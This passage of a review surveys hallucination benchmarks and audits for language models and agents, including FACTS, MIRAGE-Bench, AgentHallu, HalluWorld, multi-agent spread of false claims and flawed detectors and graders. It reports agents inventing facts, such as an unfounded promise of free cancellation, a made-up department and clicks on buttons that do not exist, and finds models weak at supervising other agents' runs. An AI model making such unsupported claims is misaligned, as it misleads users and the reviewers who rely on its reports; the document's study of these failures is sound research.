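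An average of accuracies also counts abstentions as errors. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 67.6% of the Parametric questions and scored 16.0% on that test, which lowered its total. It was right on about half of the questions it answered. Cheng and colleagues report this "attempted accuracy" but don't use it in the total. If they used it for the Parametric part and left everything else unchanged, GPT-5-mini would move from 12th place among 15 models to 5th, and GPT-5 would overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro.

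The Grounding test treats evasion differently, by counting it as inaccuracy. Two judge models decide whether the document supports every claim in the response, and a single unsupported claim makes the response inaccurate. A very vague response could pass that check, so the judges also reject responses that don't meaningfully address the request. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" doesn't help someone who asked for the reasons, so it counts as inaccurate even if it is true. The resulting score again mixes false answers with unhelpful ones.

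Judging automatically whether the document supports a response is difficult. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. They used the F1 score to measure how well each judge recognised unsupported responses. This score combines the share of flagged responses that were actually unsupported with the share of unsupported responses that were flagged. The two judges they chose scored about 46 and 50 out of 100.

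### Why the scores do not combine

Even two tests of the same ability can give different results. AA-Omniscience and the Parametric part of FACTS both ask short factual questions that models answer from memory. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 36% for accuracy and GPT-5 scored 39%. On FACTS, they scored 33% and 56%. AA-Omniscience takes its questions from professional and academic sources and encourages abstention, while FACTS uses topics that many users have shown interest in and facts that appear in Wikipedia. A model's score therefore depends on the test's questions and instructions as well as on the model.

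Combining different types of error is harder still. Adding a rate of false answers to a rate of false steps requires deciding how many false steps count as much as one false answer. There is no natural ratio, and the finding that most false steps never reach the answer suggests that it would vary from task to task. A score for locating other people's errors can't meaningfully be added to either rate. One can always average the percentages, but the weights would imply a judgement about which errors matter, even if nobody made it deliberately.

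The table lists the design choices behind the main tests. It includes *When Benchmarks Age*, which counts outdated test items, because temporal errors can come from the answer key as well as the model.

| Test or study | Standard of truth | Unit counted | Treatment of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Reference answer from an authoritative source | Answer | Zero in the net score; lowers the hallucination rate; no credit in accuracy |
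| FACTS Parametric | Reference answer that Wikipedia supports | Answer | No credit in accuracy; excluded from attempted accuracy |
| FACTS Search | Reference answer that three people confirmed | Answer | No credit in accuracy; excluded from attempted accuracy |
| FACTS Grounding | The document in the prompt | Whole response; one unsupported claim fails it | Inaccurate if the response does not address the request |
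| FACTS Multimodal | A list of facts, the image and common knowledge | Whole response; one contradiction fails it | Fails, because the essential facts are missing |
| Object-level image tests | The image | Object | Depends on the test |
| ProcessBench and *LSR-Ben* | A label for the first error in a given solution | Position of the first false step | No such option; the model must name a step or approve them all |
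| *AudioProcessBench* | The recording and the preceding steps | Step, including some that inherit an error | Not part of the rule for labelling steps |
| *When Benchmarks Age* | The present state of the world | Item in an existing benchmark | Does not affect whether an item is outdated |

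## Benchmarks that follow an agent through a whole task

An agent can make a false statement and still reach the right result. If the traveller in the Portland example had meant Oregon, the agent would have made the same unsupported guess about the city and the same unfounded promise of free cancellation, but a benchmark that checked only the booking would have given it full marks. An agent can also fail without stating anything false, for example when the last cheap seat sells while it is paying and it reports that it could not book the flight.

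A success rate is therefore a poor substitute for a hallucination rate. To measure hallucination in agents, researchers have to decide which steps within a run to examine and what to compare them with.

### Freezing a risky moment

Agents seldom take the same path through a task twice, so a situation where the agent could easily hallucinate may arise at step 12 of one attempt and never arise in the next. MIRAGE-Bench (Zhang et al.) handles this by freezing the run just before the agent is likely to go wrong.

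The researchers gave agents tasks in six existing test environments, which included websites, software repositories and the office tools of an imaginary company. After the agents had run for tens of steps, the researchers read the records and picked out the risky moments, keeping only those where the agent's context held enough evidence for a correct decision. They then saved the agent's full context at each moment, which consisted of the instructions, the history of the run and the latest observation. Any model can propose the next action from this snapshot. To add test cases, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite some of the observations, for example by replacing a colleague's question with another.

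The benchmark sorts hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the instructions, the history of the run or the environment. For example, an agent that repeats a completed step contradicts the history.

In one snapshot, an agent has asked a colleague, Huang Jie, for the list of people at an all-hands meeting. Huang Jie asks which department organised the meeting, and the agent's context doesn't contain the answer. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped and asked the user who had set the task.

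A model judge, also o4-mini, grades each response. It first identifies the trap in the snapshot, then gives 2 points for a faithful action and 0 for a hallucinated one. It gives 1 point for an incomplete action, such as continuing to search for a missing field without inventing it or reporting it missing. DeepSeek's reply scored 0, and would have scored 0 even if Engineering had organised the meeting, because the benchmark grades whether the agent had grounds for its action.

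The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0. The table gives it for three of the models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Risky situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a question the agent can't answer | 37.1% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| An action did not have the expected effect | 20.5% | 26.9% | 38.5% |
| The goal is impossible | 45.7% | 41.2% | 59.3% |
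| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| The history contains repeated actions | 32.5% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| The history contains errors that the environment has pointed out | 18.5% | 32.5% | 31.1% |
| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| All snapshots | 29.0% | 30.8% | 33.9% |

The models did worst on impossible goals. When a user asked for something the page did not offer, they often acted as if the necessary button existed and tried to click it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on conversations causes this by encouraging a model to fill gaps with something plausible, but they did not test this explanation.

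These rates don't measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the snapshots for their risk of hallucination. Differences of a few points between models also mean little, since the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample of 160. The test ends after one action, so it can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake on the next step.

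### Finding the step that went wrong first

A developer who wants to fix an agent needs to know where a run went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to find that point. It contains 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, or software packages for building agents. The tasks covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday requests and tool use. The runs averaged 7.6 steps, and the longest had 43.

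A run counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the reference answer, which was the case for 443 of the 693. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

Here τ is the original run, y(τ) is its answer and y* is the reference answer. τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run as it would have continued if step t had been right. In one example, an agent had to work with three regions called X, Y and Z. In step 1, it matched the letters to the wrong regions. It then used those wrong matches in a Python program, which ran correctly but gave a wrong answer. Step 1 is responsible for the error, although the wrong number first appeared later.

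This definition makes hallucination depend on the outcome. A run with an invented fact but a correct answer counts as free of hallucination, and the Portland run would have passed if the user had wanted Oregon. The definition also treats every plausible wrong answer as a hallucination. Some of the benchmark's categories are similarly broad. One covers incorrect messages from the user, and another includes cases where the agent left out a tool call it needed, which many researchers would call an omission.

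Ten annotators with graduate-level training marked the steps responsible for hallucinations. They read each run and traced the error back to its source, with help from worked solutions drafted by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than rerunning the agent with a corrected step. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

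Liu and colleagues then gave complete runs to 13 models and asked each one to name the responsible step. For each type of error, the table shows the percentage of hallucinated runs in which a model chose the same step as the annotators.

| Model | All types | Reasoning | User's message | Retrieval | Planning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 |
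| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 | 54.2 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.0 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 30.5 | 26.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 26.8 | 31.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 28.8 | 41.1 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Random baseline | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

The eight open models averaged 10.9%, little better than the random baseline. Tool errors were the hardest to find, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge can check a false inference from the text alone but has to track the state of the environment to find a bad tool call.

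Longer runs also made the task harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Part of this decline occurs because a longer run has more steps to choose from. GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it was shown the run one step at a time and asked after each step whether a hallucination had occurred, but this method more than tripled the input tokens.

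The models were not much better at the simpler task of judging whether a run contained any hallucination. GPT-5 did best, with an accuracy of 70.6%, but labeling every run as hallucinated would have been 63.9% accurate.

The benchmark probably makes the models look worse than they would on an ordinary collection of runs, because Liu and colleagues discarded every run on which four of the 13 models they tested gave the same verdict and named the same step. The results therefore describe difficult cases, but they are still evidence against a common plan for supervising agents, in which a second model reads the record of a run and reports where the agent went wrong.

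### Checking answers against a fully known world

Human annotators often disagree about which step is responsible because the truth about a real task is hard to establish. Another approach is to build an artificial world in which a program has access to every fact. This requires a definition of hallucination precise enough for a program to apply. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes one.

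They start from a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions would call it correct. The disagreement disappears once they specify the following:

- **A reference world**, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories of the interaction, and R is the set of rules that determine which combinations can occur.
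- **A view function**, V, which selects the part of the world that is relevant to the input and so determines what the model can observe.
- **A conflict policy**, P, which determines which source wins when two of them disagree, for example that the passage overrides general knowledge.

Together, these make it possible to label every claim in an output true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim visible to the user is false. In the Holmes example, the answer is a hallucination if the policy puts the passage first, but not if it puts the real world first.

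The definition separates hallucinations from other failures, such as planning errors, in which an agent knows exactly where everything is but still chooses a bad route. It also handles claims whose truth changes during a run. "The agent can see the key" may be false until the agent picks up a lamp and true afterwards, so such claims cannot be checked against a fixed list of answers.

This definition is narrower than one that includes unsupported statements. If the reference world contains the hotel's actual terms, the Portland agent's "free cancellation" is true or false. If it contains only what the agent had read, the claim is unknown, so it doesn't count as a hallucination even though the agent had no grounds for it. The definition also excludes a false line in a plan that no user sees.

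*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition by asking models questions about gridworlds (simple maps with rooms, doors, fires and floods), chess positions, and records of work in a computer terminal. For the first two, a program derives the right answers from the state of the map or from a chess engine. For the terminal, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from a record of how the files had changed. All the scoring is automatic, with no model judge.

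The questions fall into five types. Perception questions are about the current observation, such as whether a room contains a key. Memory questions need information from several earlier observations. Consequence questions are about what an action will cause, such as which floor tiles will be passable after the water rises. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that it can't determine the answer. Compound questions combine evidence from several places. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for two models that reasoned before answering.

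| Type of question | Gridworld: GPT-5.5 | Gridworld: Opus 4.6 | Chess: GPT-5.5 | Chess: Opus 4.6 | Terminal: GPT-5.5 | Terminal: Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequences | 25.3 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 3.4 | – | – | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
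| All questions | 5.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 24.7 | 5.9 | 15.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely misperceive what is in front of them, but still make mistakes when they have to remember earlier states or predict consequences. The gridworld results support this, especially for predicting consequences, but the chess and terminal results fit it less well. In chess, GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes, while Opus 4.6 got more than a fifth of the perception questions wrong. Some of those questions, such as whether a piece is defended, take some inference as well as reading the board. In the terminal, both models' main weakness was failing to say that the record did not contain the answer.

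Written text in the gridworld seems to distract models from their own observations. In one level, Opus 4.6 gave false answers 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one. In another, objects drifted down a river, and models repeated the old positions from a notice instead of working out the new ones. This effect matters for agents because their own earlier plans are also text in their context.

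When Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, its error rate in the gridworld fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on perception questions but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about consequences. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of predictions gives the model more chances to invent an intermediate state.

The terminal test is the most realistic of the three, but the tested models answered questions about a record of tasks carried out by GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. The results therefore show how well a model can follow another agent's long run, rather than how well it keeps track of its own.

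### How errors add up over a run

Small improvements in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance that a long run is free of error. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99% reliability, this chance falls below one half after 69 steps and is about 37% after 100. Over 100 steps, it is less than 1% at 95% reliability and about 90% at 99.9%.

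Real runs differ from this calculation because their steps are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If it catches half of its errors before they do any damage, the effective reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it catches nine out of ten, the chance is about 90%.

An agent may also build on its mistakes, as the Portland agent did when it searched for hotels in the wrong city. Suppose its reliability is 99% per step until the first error and 90% from then on. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the lower reliability applies only after the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 4.3. A reviewer then has more mistakes to undo, and the later errors may make the first one harder to find.

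Errors may also be concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 98% of steps right in the other half, its average per-step reliability is still 99%, but about 57% of its 100-step runs will be error-free.

Evidence on how often agents repair errors is limited. Two situations in MIRAGE-Bench come close to testing this, because the history given to the model already contains mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated in 32.5% of the snapshots with repeated actions and in 18.5% of those with explicit error feedback from the environment. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 33.3% and 32.5%. Clear feedback may help some models and do little for others, although the two sets of snapshots also differed in other ways. In both sets, the models were given a history to continue and could take only one action.

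*HalluWorld* compares acting and reading more directly. In one version of its gridworld test, models answered questions while they moved through the map themselves, and in another they answered the same questions from a record of an identical path. Liu and colleagues found that moving through the map often reduced false answers from reasoning models, by as much as 13.2%, especially on questions about consequences and uncertainty. Feedback from the world seems to correct some mistakes. But moving through the map could also increase errors on questions about memory and on long tasks, presumably because the model had to navigate at the same time. An agent's own doubts are a less promising safeguard than feedback, because agents are poor at predicting whether their runs will succeed.

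### False claims that pass from one agent to another

Some systems divide a task among several agents that read one another's messages. One agent may catch another's mistake. But if several agents repeat a claim that only one of them made up, the claim could look better supported than it is.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with six agents running on different language models. The agents answered 1,317 questions from two public quiz sets over five rounds, and after the first round each one saw the answers of the agents connected to it. Jamshidi models the probability that agent i adopts a claim k from agent j as

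P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

where c is agent j's confidence in the claim, D is how much the two agents' answers differ in meaning, and S reflects the sender's position in the network. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With positive weights β, a confident claim from a well-connected agent spreads easily, even if it is false.

Without a defence, 11.8% of the agents' individual claims were both unsupported and incorrect. Jamshidi also calculates a reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology. False claims keep spreading when it is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. It was 1.08 on average and 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. A defence that checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated the worst of them lowered the share of false claims to 7.2% and the average reproduction number to 0.81.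 The paper also reports that "propagation resistance" rose from 0.882 to 0.928, but these values are one minus the share of false claims, so they add no new evidence.

In this controlled simulation of teamwork, the agents only answered quiz questions and read one another's answers, whereas agents in a working system usually have different jobs and can use tools. The reproduction number of 1.08 is also close enough to 1 that a modest change in the set-up could reverse the conclusion. The experiment shows that false claims can spread this way, but not how often they do in systems that people use.

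Records of agents at work would be better evidence. *AgentHallu* contains 187 runs from two frameworks, Magentic-One and OWL, in which a coordinating agent hands parts of the task to specialised ones. But it has no category for errors in the messages between agents, so its results don't distinguish false claims passed from one agent to another from those a single agent carried forward. Lin and colleagues include communication among five possible types of agent hallucination, alongside reasoning, execution, perception and memory, but they don't measure how common each type is.

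### When one hallucination cancels the credit

A benchmark that awards points for each correct part of a task can give a high score to work that is unsafe to use. For example, a legal memo may identify nearly every risk in a takeover but invent one clause. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives such a memo no credit.

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, designed the LAB benchmark's 120 private tasks to resemble client work in 24 areas of legal practice. The agent must find what matters in a closed set of documents and produce a document that a senior lawyer could review. Experts write a list of criteria for each task. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a task in which an agent reviews the contracts of a fictional software company before a $458 million acquisition. Its 57 criteria cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

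Three model judges each decide whether the work meets every criterion, and the score for a task is the share of judges that decide it does. Version 1.1 also checks the work against the documents. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. A minor hallucination, which is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, does not lower the score.

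The table shows five results from early December 2026.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, met more criteria than any other model in the top 15 but came tenth. It averaged more than one material hallucination per task, which a score based on the criteria alone would not have counted. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same final score but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task. At most about 3% of its tasks can have contained one, so nearly all of its failures came from criteria it did not meet.

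The final scores are low mainly because each task has so many criteria. If a typical task had 57 criteria and a model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all less than 4% of the time. Astra for Law scored 20.8%, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in some of the tasks, as in the calculation for runs whose errors cluster.

The rule discourages unsupported statements, but it doesn't fully remove the reward for guessing. If an agent can't establish a fact that the criteria require, it scores zero whether it omits the fact or guesses wrong, but a correct guess can still pass. The penalty works better against invented details that no criterion requires. Listing material hallucinations separately is useful because the final score can hide them.

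The check covers only the finished document, so an agent that misread a contract but noticed and corrected its mistake gets full credit. That is reasonable when the client will see only the memo, but less so if the agent emailed the other side's lawyers before correcting the mistake.

Rule changes also make it hard to follow progress. Under the first version, which had no hallucination check, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 14.2% for Claude Fable 5, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. Vals AI, another company that tests models, runs its own modified version of Harvey's benchmark and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

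### Images, long tasks and mixed errors

The three benchmarks that examine the steps within a run all use only text. The models in MIRAGE-Bench receive a written description of each web page, *HalluWorld* represents its maps and chessboards as text characters, and *AgentHallu* leaves out images and sound. An agent that works from screenshots could misread a price or overlook a greyed-out button, then make a plan consistent with what it thought it saw. Artificial Analysis runs a multimodal test in which agents work from material such as architectural drawings and clinical scans. It describes this as a test of whether they can produce what a professional would, so a failing result would not show where the run first went wrong.

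These benchmarks also lack long tasks. The longest run in *AgentHallu* has 43 steps, and *HalluWorld* cuts the middle out of terminal records longer than 60,000 characters. An agent that works for several days may have to summarise its notes when they no longer fit in its context, and the summary can present a guess as fact. Files and prices may also change between when the agent reads them and when it acts on them. If accuracy at finding the first faulty step already drops after ten steps, human annotators would probably also struggle to label runs that last for days.

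No single test covers the different kinds of error with one set of labels. Lin and colleagues' classification, which divides their five types into nine subtypes and traces them to eighteen causes, gives an idea of what that would involve. Existing benchmarks label the same error differently. Forgetting a result from an earlier step counts as unfaithfulness to the agent's history in MIRAGE-Bench and as a memory error in *HalluWorld*. In *AgentHallu*, it might count as a planning, reasoning or tool error, or as no error if the answer turned out right. A developer who reduced the hallucination rate on one of these benchmarks would have to run the others to find out whether the agent had improved more generally.

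## Audits of definitions, detectors and automatic judges

A detector's score depends on which answers the researchers labelled as hallucinations. If the labels are wrong or lump different things together, a high score may mean very little. Since 2025, several studies have tested the labels, the detectors and the automatic judges.

### What 91 papers mean by hallucination

Kim and colleagues examined 91 text-focused papers that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 of them (35%) define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 count any factual error, however tentative the wording, 19 count output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4 count output that contradicts itself.

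They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so. The survey was small, and because it was voluntary, it may have attracted authors who care about definitions.

The same answer can count as a hallucination under one definition and not under another. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the reference text doesn't mention 1797, they count the addition as a hallucination even if it is true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, include "procedural" hallucinations, which are true statements that a model reached by faulty reasoning or without support in its training data. Kim and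 colleagues would not count true statements of either kind, because they are not incorrect. The formal definition that Cossio adopts covers any mismatch with the correct output, which would include a wrong guess that came with a warning.

The disagreement predates chatbots. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* found that researchers asked human raters to judge "faithfulness", "factual consistency" or "fidelity", though all of these studies were meant to measure whether a text agreed with its source.

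### One question in thirty wordings

Kim and colleagues propose a test that divides wrong answers by whether the model can be brought to give the right one. Suppose someone asks a model where Barack Obama was born and it answers "Chicago". The researchers ask again in up to 30 other wordings, such as "What is Barack Obama's birthplace?", none of which adds a hint. They also vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. The error then gets one of three labels:

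- **Semantic illusion.** At least one attempt produces "Honolulu". The model can retrieve the fact but doesn't do so reliably.
- **Expressed uncertainty.** No attempt is right, but in at least one the model says that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- **Confabulation.** Every attempt is wrong and the model never voices doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark.

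The labels are meant to indicate a remedy. A better prompt may fix a semantic illusion, but fixing a confabulation probably requires information that the model lacks. In the audit, 14 of the papers that distinguished hallucination from uncertainty, or used one as a signal of the other, concluded that models needed new knowledge. Most of the 14 had not tested whether rewording the question removed the error.

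About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. But an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one paraphrase correctly, which can happen by luck. A model that guesses independently among ten equally likely answers has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the results, because for the typical semantic illusion, one model was right on 17% of the paraphrases and the other on 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Luck could still cause mislabelling when a question has only a few plausible answers.

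Testing more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model cannot produce the fact.

### What fourteen methods catch and correct

The researchers applied the test to 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered short factual questions from memory. The researchers labelled the errors twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, then with an added instruction that allowed "I don't know". The methods saw only the original question in both cases, so the added instruction changed only the labels.

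The table shows how the errors divided and how seven uncertainty-based detectors performed. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of hallucination.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average detector score, answer-only | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
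| Average detector score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, answer-only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Adding one instruction moved most confabulations into the uncertain class. These small models could often express some uncertainty, but did so only when the instructions allowed it.

The detectors gave their highest scores to the uncertain class under both sets of labels. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because they don't count uncertainty as hallucination, and they warn that a detector can look good simply by flagging admissions of ignorance. The warning is sensible, but the second set of labels is weak evidence for it. A question enters the uncertain class if the model voices doubt in any attempt, even if its original answer was confident. Most questions in this class had counted as confabulations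 before the extra instruction. The model had answered them wrongly and without any sign of doubt, so a detector was right to flag those answers. The first set of labels avoids this problem, but only 2% of its errors are in the uncertain class.

The 50.4% miss rate for the remaining confabulations should also be interpreted cautiously, because it varied widely between the seven methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points) and confabulations were by then only 4% of the errors. Out of 100 errors, the detectors would have missed about 2 confabulations, 23 semantic illusions and 10 errors from the uncertain class, so a developer who wanted to catch more errors of this kind would do better to start with the semantic illusions.

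The correction results support the distinction more clearly. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Three methods that added outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of the confabulations they flagged, and they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often did not include the missing fact. If so, these results are better evidence about those three methods than about what a good search could achieve.

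In the Portland example, the agent's promise of free cancellation would probably behave like a confabulation. The agent could learn the hotel's terms by opening the page, but not from a reworded request. The experiment didn't cover such cases because its models had no tools, and it is not yet known whether larger models' errors divide in the same way.

### Graders that count matching words

To test a detector on thousands of answers, researchers need an automatic way to decide which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE, a family of measures that compare the words of an answer with those of a reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer (P) and by the length of the reference (R), and combines the two:

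ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

A common rule treats an answer as wrong if this score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Honolulu" and a model answers "Barack Obama was born in the city of Honolulu in Hawaii". Only one of the answer's eleven words matches, so P is 1/11, R is 1 and the score is 0.17. The rule therefore marks this true answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 June 1990" and the model answers "12 June 1991", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts a false answer.

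*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that such mistakes are worst when the grader and the detector share a bias. Random grading errors make a detector look closer to chance but don't favor one detector over another. But if the grader's errors are related to something a detector responds to, the evaluation can rank detectors in the wrong order.

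Length is one such factor. Consider 100 answers, half of them correct, with equal numbers of long and short answers in each half. A detector that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Now suppose the grader marks the 25 long, correct answers as wrong. Of the 75 answers labeled wrong, 50 are long, and all 25 labeled correct are short. The detector's AUROC rises to 0.83, although it is no better at identifying wrong answers. If the grader had marked 25 correct answers wrong at random, the AUROC would have stayed at about 0.5.

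Real detectors can have this bias by accident. One simple method uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with each additional token, so it tends to treat long answers as uncertain. ROUGE-L also tends to mark long answers wrong. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven graders and found that the ranking of detectors changed with the grader. Using answer length alone as a detector did fairly well under graders based on matching words, but came last when a language model did the grading.

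*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much detectors' scores depend on the grader. It compared ROUGE-L with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, on answers to three sets of questions. The table gives average AUROCs for four detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, while Eigenscore and eRank use patterns in the model's internal activity.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, model judge |
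|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Under ROUGE-L, eRank looks better than semantic entropy for Llama, but under the model judge it is clearly worse. The paper's most striking figure is the 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on one set of questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% is the difference divided by the lower score, and dividing by the original score would give 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, perplexity still lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy, however, scored slightly higher for Llama under the model judge.

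The researchers also repeated sentences in the models' answers without changing the facts, and the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one set of questions.

Answer length does give some information about errors, because wrong answers tended to be longer in this study, even according to the model judge. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of repeated answers detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy, so a new detector should at least outperform a word count. This result conflicts with the other study, where length ranked last, but that study used different models and measured the length of single answers.

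### Test sets that give the answer away

Test questions can also make detectors look better than they are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on six collections of labelled answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On HaluEval, one of these four, a program that only compared the words of the two answers, without looking inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that does equally well there may have learned how invented answers are usually phrased.

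The other two collections contain freely written answers. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that used no labels were close to chance. On RAGTruth, where models answer from documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This is a poor result for detectors that rely on internal activity, but the study used only 500 RAGTruth answers, of which a fifth were used for testing, so it could have missed a weak signal.

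The labels may explain part of the difference between the two collections. Experts labelled RAGTruth by hand, and an automatic judge labelled HaluBench. A probe that predicts such a judge's verdicts may not have learned to predict the truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test this explanation, and the collections also differ in other ways.

A broader problem is that some researchers, to save the cost of human labelling, instruct a model to write a hallucination and then label the result as one. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a trained detector had an F1 score of 99.6% on these requested errors in HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made naturally. The lower scores are still well above what the detector would get by flagging everything, so natural errors are partly detectable. Detectors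 that read the text may find errors that those based on the model's internal activity miss.

Asking a model to produce errors on purpose also leads to wrong labels. A model told to write something false may write something true, and the examples labeled correct may contain natural hallucinations that nobody noticed. Chen and colleagues checked 23 existing test sets for detectors against seven requirements, including natural errors and human labels, and none met all seven.

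Their own collection, TRIVIA+, meets all seven, with up to six human labels per example. To find likely errors, they first selected questions where one model's answer had a low ROUGE score. People then labelled the answers, so ROUGE did not decide what counted as wrong, but the selection may still have favored long answers. Because of this selection, the 35% of examples that contain hallucinations should not be read as a natural rate.

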